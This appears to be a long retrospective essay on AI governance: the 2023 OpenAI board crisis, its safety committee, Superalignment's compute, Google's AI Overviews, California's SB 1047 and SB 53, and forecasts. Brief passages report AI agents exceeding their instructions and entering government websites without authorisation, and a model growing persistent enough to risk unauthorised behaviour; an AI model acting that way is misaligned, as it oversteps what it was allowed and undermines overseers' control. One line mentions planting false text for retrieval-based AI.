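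McCauley, another outside director, had also lost faith in Altman. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said in her deposition, according to The Mendocino Voice. Altman testified that he believed he was honest and trustworthy, and that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with the board.

The evidence also makes the firing look more political than it did in Toner's telling. Keach Hagey, author of the Altman biography *The Optimist* (2025), had reported in the Wall Street Journal that Sutskever was waiting for the right moment to replace Altman. Sutskever confirmed this under oath. He had been waiting for a board whose members were mostly "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he had one after several members left in 2023.

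### The law firm's review and the new board's reply

After Altman's return, two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report.

According to the summary, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust led to the firing and that the board's original statement accurately gave its reasons. It also found that the directors acted within their powers but moved too quickly to make a full inquiry or let Altman respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", which is a weaker finding than it sounds, because a board can have good reason to dismiss someone without being obliged to. The LessWrong evaluation added that law firms usually leave such judgements to the client.

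Taylor, by then the board's chair, sent the podcast a statement saying he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the matter. He cited WilmerHale's finding that the firing had not arisen from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* reported that OpenAI used this finding to rebut Toner. But she had accused Altman of misleading the board, which is not on that list. Even her complaint about safety was about the accuracy of what he told the directors, not whether a product was dangerous.

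Taylor only declined to argue with Toner point by point, so Mowshowitz read too much into her statement when he thought it came close to confirming Toner's account. The published summary is better evidence for Toner because it attributes the firing to a loss of trust, though it does not say whether the directors were right to lose it.

In a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, Toner described reports that a research breakthrough called Q* had influenced the board's decision as "totally false". News reports after the firing had suggested that the breakthrough alarmed the board.

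Shortly before the podcast came out, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies need outside regulation. They stood by the firing and complained that OpenAI had given few specific reasons for clearing Altman and had not released WilmerHale's report. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept this account of events. They wrote that Toner and McCauley had both given "ample input" to the review, and that the new board had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. Readers on LessWrong objected that his behaviour towards the new directors was little evidence of how he had treated the old ones.

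Mowshowitz thought the Economist article was too cautious. In "OpenAI: Fallout" he complained that it was unspecific and left out incidents that reporters had already described. He concluded, correctly, that the former directors were still holding back. Toner mentioned screenshots and documentation on the podcast, but she did not tell the public that Sutskever had written a 52-page memo.

He also argued that Toner and McCauley could not really stand by the firing, since they were two of the four directors who let Altman return. This is less convincing, because a director could think the firing was justified and still conclude that OpenAI would not survive it with nearly all the staff threatening to leave.

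### Why the board kept its plan secret

Toner said the directors expected Altman to do everything in his power to undermine them if he learned of the plan, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. Sutskever gave the same reason for not showing Altman the memo, testifying that if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

The board could have prepared better while keeping its plans secret. Mowshowitz pointed out that its members had talked for weeks without a leak. In that time they could have drafted a proper explanation and asked the complaining executives for statements on the record. Lopatto and Field report from Altman's testimony that the board would not tell him how he had failed to be candid. He warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's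 inexperience.

Toner gave several reasons why the staff then sided with Altman. Employees heard early on that he had to return immediately, with a board of his choosing, or the company would be destroyed. Some were about to make a lot of money from a tender offer, while others cared about their colleagues and their work. People who had bad experiences with Altman feared he would retaliate if they opposed him and he came back anyway.

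These reasons are plausible, but they don't show that most employees privately agreed with the board. More than 750 people signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. In it, they complained that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations. Murati's signature came first, though she had supplied much of the directors' evidence. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and did not realise "that she was the wind".

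### Whether silence saved Altman

In "OpenAI: Fallout", Mowshowitz suggested that the exit agreements had helped Altman regain his job. He thought that without them, former employees could have described their experiences of Altman in November 2023, and the firing might plausibly have lasted. He considered this rather probable if the directors had also spoken freely.

The argument assumes that former staff had something important to reveal, that the agreements stopped them from revealing it, and that they could have changed their old colleagues' minds within days. The first assumption has some support. Geoffrey Irving, who worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years, wrote publicly that Altman was always nice to him but had lied to him "on various occasions" and treated others worse. Several such accounts at once would have given some substance to the board's vague statement.

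But the people with the most important evidence had not left OpenAI. The directors chose not to explain themselves, and Murati chose not to tell her team what she had told the board. The exit agreements can't account for either choice. They also can't account for much of the staff's behaviour, because most current employees did not yet know what OpenAI would ask them to sign when they left.

The tender offer would have helped Altman even if everyone had spoken freely, because employees who accepted that he was dishonest would still have risked a large payout by siding with the board. But Heath reports that Sutskever held $4 billion in vested shares when he voted to fire Altman. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity, and that he later signed the staff letter to keep the company from being destroyed.

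More openness would also have hurt the board. Sutskever recalled that, on the weekend after the firing, the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. He was very unhappy with the idea and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter. He also confirmed that she had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. In their letter, OpenAI staff quoted that remark as proof that the board was unfit to oversee the company.

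Mowshowitz makes a stronger case about the directors' silence than about that of former staff. The directors could have shown employees parts of Sutskever's memo or asked Murati to repeat her criticisms in public, and neither step depended on the exit agreements. Either step might still have failed, but it would have answered the letter's complaint about evidence. The directors may not have seen the need. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way" about losing Altman.

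## The rest of the issue: a safety committee, wrong search answers, a California bill and forecasts

On 28 May 2024, the day Toner's interview came out, OpenAI's new board set up a Safety and Security Committee, whose first task was to review the company's safety processes. Toner had complained that the old board could not tell how well those processes were working. Mowshowitz wrote only a few lines about the committee in issue 66, and far more about Google's search engine and a California bill. He also commented on several forecasts that readers can now compare with events.

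### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee and said it had begun training its next major model, which Mowshowitz expected to become GPT-5. Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman, and Altman. Five senior employees joined them, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and alignment science, so six of the nine members worked for the company whose safeguards they were reviewing. The committee had 90 days to evaluate and improve those safeguards and report to the full board.

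Mowshowitz welcomed the committee as necessary and as a good test of whether OpenAI would do the bare minimum. But he called it "no substitute for Superalignment", because a committee can decide whether a finished model is safe enough to release, while Superalignment was trying to work out how anyone could control a model smarter than its makers. A committee can't apply such a method until someone invents it. Mowshowitz did not object to Altman's seat on the committee, which is surprising because he was accusing Altman of a pattern of deception that same week.

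OpenAI published the results in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) on 16 September, three weeks after the 90 days ran out. The committee made recommendations on governance, security, openness, outside testing and a single safety framework for new models, and OpenAI said it was adopting them. The most concrete change was that the committee became an independent board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone. The employees were no longer members, and neither was Altman, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns.

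Much of the rest was vague. OpenAI promised to "explore more opportunities" for independent testing and said it was considering an industry body for sharing information about security threats. None of the recommendations set aside computing power for the research that Superalignment had been doing.

The committee's position became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to weigh a public purpose as well as profit. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object in return for commitments, which the Delaware Department of Justice listed in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under these commitments, the committee stays with the nonprofit that controls the company and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair may not be a director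 of the company but can attend the company's board meetings. Kolter said in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the committee's work covered the whole range of safety and security problems that come with widely used AI, well beyond "existential concerns".

These powers are much stronger than those Mowshowitz was judging, but it is hard to tell from outside how the committee uses them. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to balance that against the danger of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the delay. The report does not mention the committee, so the delay is evidence that OpenAI will hold back a release,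 but not that the committee made it do so.

The committee also depends on employees for its information, much as the old board did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. If the Financial Times is right, the committee must rely more on Jain for an overall view.

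Two later changes should help. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, including METR, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. This is far more than the "opportunities" OpenAI offered to explore in 2024. Korbak and colleagues' first recommendation, in their October letter to the committee and others, was that OpenAI keep its promise to let such assessors in.

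### The computing power promised to Superalignment

When OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Ten months later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to this. His half-dozen sources said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. The team did publish a paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but a source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

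One of the sources pointed out that OpenAI had never explained how to count the 20 per cent, which could have meant a fifth of the compute in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or almost nothing until the last year. Mowshowitz dismissed this defence as "Obvious Nonsense" in "OpenAI: Fallout". He was right that it fails, because OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in its first year and so could not have kept the promise even by delivering most of the compute in year four.

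Five sources said the team's access to chips got worse after the November 2023 board crisis, while another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be true, since Sutskever was the only member with enough standing to argue for a larger share, and he never returned to work after the crisis.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a more precise figure from a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its actual share of the company's compute at between 1 and 2 per cent. A researcher on the team said most of that was on the oldest chips. OpenAI disputes the claim that it was saving better hardware for profitable work. Leike told the magazine that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool". When he complained about the shortage, Murati reportedly told him the commitment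 had never been realistic.

The two percentages are not directly comparable because OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, while the later figure is a share of the company's growing total. But Kahn's sources measured against the original amount and still found that the share was nowhere near 20 per cent.

Fortune (2024) quoted Leike's statement that he would "continue the superalignment mission" at Anthropic. His new team would work on supervising AI at tasks that people can't easily check, training strong models with weaker ones, and getting AI to do alignment research. Mowshowitz commented that people whose talents are not supported take them elsewhere. John Schulman, who sat on OpenAI's new committee as head of alignment science, followed Leike to Anthropic that August.

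### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google shows above its ordinary search results. Google launched them across the United States in May 2024, and within days people were sharing absurd examples. The most famous advised mixing glue into pizza sauce to make the cheese stick.

To produce the summary, the search engine finds pages that seem to match the question, and a language model condenses them into an answer. The search engine found an old Reddit joke about putting non-toxic glue in the sauce because it closely matched the question, and the model repeated it as advice. In an ordinary hallucination, by contrast, the model makes something up. Mowshowitz noted that Google's Gemini chatbot was not giving such answers. He blamed the combination of search, AI selection and the need to respond almost instantly at very little cost.

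The obvious remedy was to have a stronger model check each answer before Google displayed it, but this would take too long. Issue 66 discusses three others:

- **Answer from each page separately, then combine the answers.** If one page in ten recommends glue, the other nine outvote it. The researcher Tong Wu proposed this mainly as a defence against people who plant false text for AI to find. It fails when the joke is the only page that addresses the question.
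- **Correct bad answers by hand.** Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suggested this for common searches. Rare ones would remain uncorrected.
- **Check common searches in advance.** Mowshowitz proposed that a capable model review the answer to any question that people ask often, when there is no hurry. Someone could still get a silly answer by inventing a new question, but ordinary users rarely would.

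Mowshowitz thought Google did not have to withdraw the feature. A collection of ridiculous examples doesn't show how often the answers are wrong, and ordinary web pages contain errors too. He tried to measure the error rate with odd questions written by GPT-4o, but Google didn't show AI Overviews for any of them. On the day issue 66 came out, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, said the company had made more than a dozen improvements, such as limiting satire and forum posts that could mislead people.

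Better measurements came in 2026, when the New York Times published an analysis for which the startup Oumi had run 4,326 factual questions through Google. AI Overviews got 85 per cent right in October 2025 and 91 per cent in February 2026, after Google switched to a newer model. Google objected that the test contained errors and did not resemble what people search for. The questions were also chosen to be hard for AI, so the error rate on everyday searches may be lower. But more than half of the correct answers in February linked to pages that did not fully support them, a larger share than in October.

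Mowshowitz argued that errors should count for more where they do more harm, and health is a clear case. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google had removed AI Overviews for some questions about liver blood tests after the newspaper showed that the summaries were misleading. Slightly different wordings of the same questions still produced AI Overviews. Correcting answers by hand can miss such variants, though a system that recognised different wordings of one question could catch more of them.

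### SB 1047 and the claim that model weights are speech

SB 1047 was a California bill to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models. In its final form it covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths. They would not have needed the state's permission to release a model. Mowshowitz called this "light touch". He contrasted it with a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which proposed requiring government approval for models trained with at least 10^24 operations and banning those trained with at least 10^25. He thought many of the fiercest attacks on the bill would have suited that plan better.

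In issue 66, Mowshowitz responds to a paper arguing that the bill violated the US constitution's protection of free speech. American courts have held that computer code can be speech, notably when the government tried to stop people from publishing encryption software. The paper extends this to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. It argues that if weights are a form of mathematical expression, the state can't make developers meet safety requirements before using them.

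Mowshowitz, who said he was not a lawyer, had two main replies. He read the earlier cases as protecting the right to distribute a program, not to run it for any purpose. He wrote that the constitution may protect someone who shouts about a fire in a theatre, but not someone who sets the theatre alight to make a point. He also thought the argument was too broad, because if an unreadable mass of numbers is speech, then so is almost anything a computer stores or does.

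The second reply is the better one. SB 1047 would have barred developers from making a model available to the public if it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, in addition to restricting what they did with their own models. Publishing weights for anyone to download is one way of making a model available. A court would have had to decide whether weights express anything to people or mainly make a machine work. Courts have allowed more regulation of what code does than of what it expresses, so the bill might well have survived. Mowshowitz wanted a ruling as soon as possible, because lawmakers would need to know if courts would block this whole approach.

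No court gave one, because the bill never became law. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September for other reasons. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, though smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which also protects some whistleblowers. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but requires much less of developers. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Large developers that break the rules face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

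SB 53 lets developers decide whether to release a dangerous model, whereas SB 1047 would have directly forbidden it. The new act instead gives the public more information about how companies handle catastrophic risk. Most of the paper's argument therefore doesn't apply to SB 53, but requiring companies to publish information raises another free speech question, because the constitution also limits what the government can force people to say.

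### Tyler Cowen on the death of the AI safety movement

On 21 May 2024 the economist Tyler Cowen declared the AI safety movement dead. He thought it had peaked in March 2023 with an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Mowshowitz objected that Cowen had misread the Schumer report and that a wide range of AI safety work had progressed that same week.

The two also disagreed about the stock market. Cowen took high share prices as evidence against existential risk, and thought people who feared such a risk should not own AI stocks. This doesn't follow, because someone who expects AI to earn enormous profits and later perhaps kill everyone has good reason to own the shares in the meantime. Betting against the shares would be pointless, since nobody would be alive to collect.

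For about a year events seemed to favour Cowen. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By September 2026 his claim looked plainly wrong. The Associated Press described a broad push within the industry to slow down work on more autonomous systems until safety measures caught up. Altman had joined the calls for a slowdown, and OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models. OpenAI's staff had their own petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which Korbak and colleagues mentioned in their letter.

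Cowen's better argument was that safety would improve as developers fixed problems when they arose, instead of taking precautions in advance. OpenAI's pause partly fits this, since it came after the company disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. Mowshowitz objects to waiting for failures because nobody can be sure that later ones will also be small enough to learn from.

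### Peter Thiel on olympiad mathematics

The investor Peter Thiel predicted that AI would solve all the problems in the mathematics olympiads within a few years. The best known of these contests, the International Mathematical Olympiad, gives school students six hard problems that require full proofs. In July 2025, less than fourteen months after issue 66, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal. AI has since proved new results in research mathematics, so progress has been, if anything, faster than Thiel predicted.

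Thiel also concluded that AI would be good for "verbal people" and bad for "math people". Mowshowitz disputed this part, arguing that being good at chess is still a sign of an able mind even though computers overtook the best players long ago. He argued that people would likewise need mathematical habits of thought to make sense of AI, even if they no longer did the calculations. He allowed that Thiel might be right if AI did all the useful work and people had only social games left to play, because mathematical skill could then lose its value. An olympiad medal for a machine doesn't settle this argument, which is about what employers and other people will value.

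### Epoch AI on self-sustaining acceleration

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published estimates in May 2024 of how much progress research effort produces in different kinds of software. AI might one day do the research that makes AI better, with each improvement speeding up the next. The estimates could help predict whether progress would then accelerate or slow down.

Epoch's measure, *r*, is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research per month. But AI finds the easiest ideas first, so the next doubling takes more research than the last. In the simplest model, it takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much.

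At *r* = 1, the next doubling needs twice the research, but the AI works twice as fast, so the time stays the same. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, and more if it is below 1. The following figures assume that the first doubling takes a year.

| Value of *r* | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
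| 0.83 | 2.3 times | 13.8 months | 43 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 10.7 months | 4.2 months |

Epoch estimated *r* at about 0.83 for Stockfish, a chess program. At that value, progress would continue but not accelerate. The other kinds of software seemed to have higher values. For the economy as a whole, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had found about 0.32, which means that each doubling takes almost nine times as much research as the last. Software seems unusually responsive to research, and its *r* is close enough to the threshold that a modest error in the estimate could change the conclusion.

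Mowshowitz expected software to score higher than the economy but had no good sense of how much higher, and he found it odd to sum up the process in a single number. He thought AI would start to accelerate its own progress at some level of ability. He could not tell from the estimates when it would reach that level, or how far it could go before hitting physical limits.

One such limit is the supply of chips for experiments. The table assumes that faster thinking is enough, but AI researchers also have to train models to find out whether an idea works. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this limit in 2025 using data from four leading AI developers. In one version of their model, extra research labour could make up for a shortage of chips, but in another, which allowed for the growing size of the most important experiments, it could not. Under the second version, self-improvement could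 stall even if *r* were above 1.

By 2026 Mowshowitz was writing that AI had begun to improve itself and that the cycle was speeding up. That alone doesn't show that *r* is above 1, because AI developers have also been buying far more chips, and more hardware can speed up progress even when *r* is below 1. To show that *r* is above 1, someone would have to separate the gains in software from the growth in computing power and find that the software gains were still accelerating.
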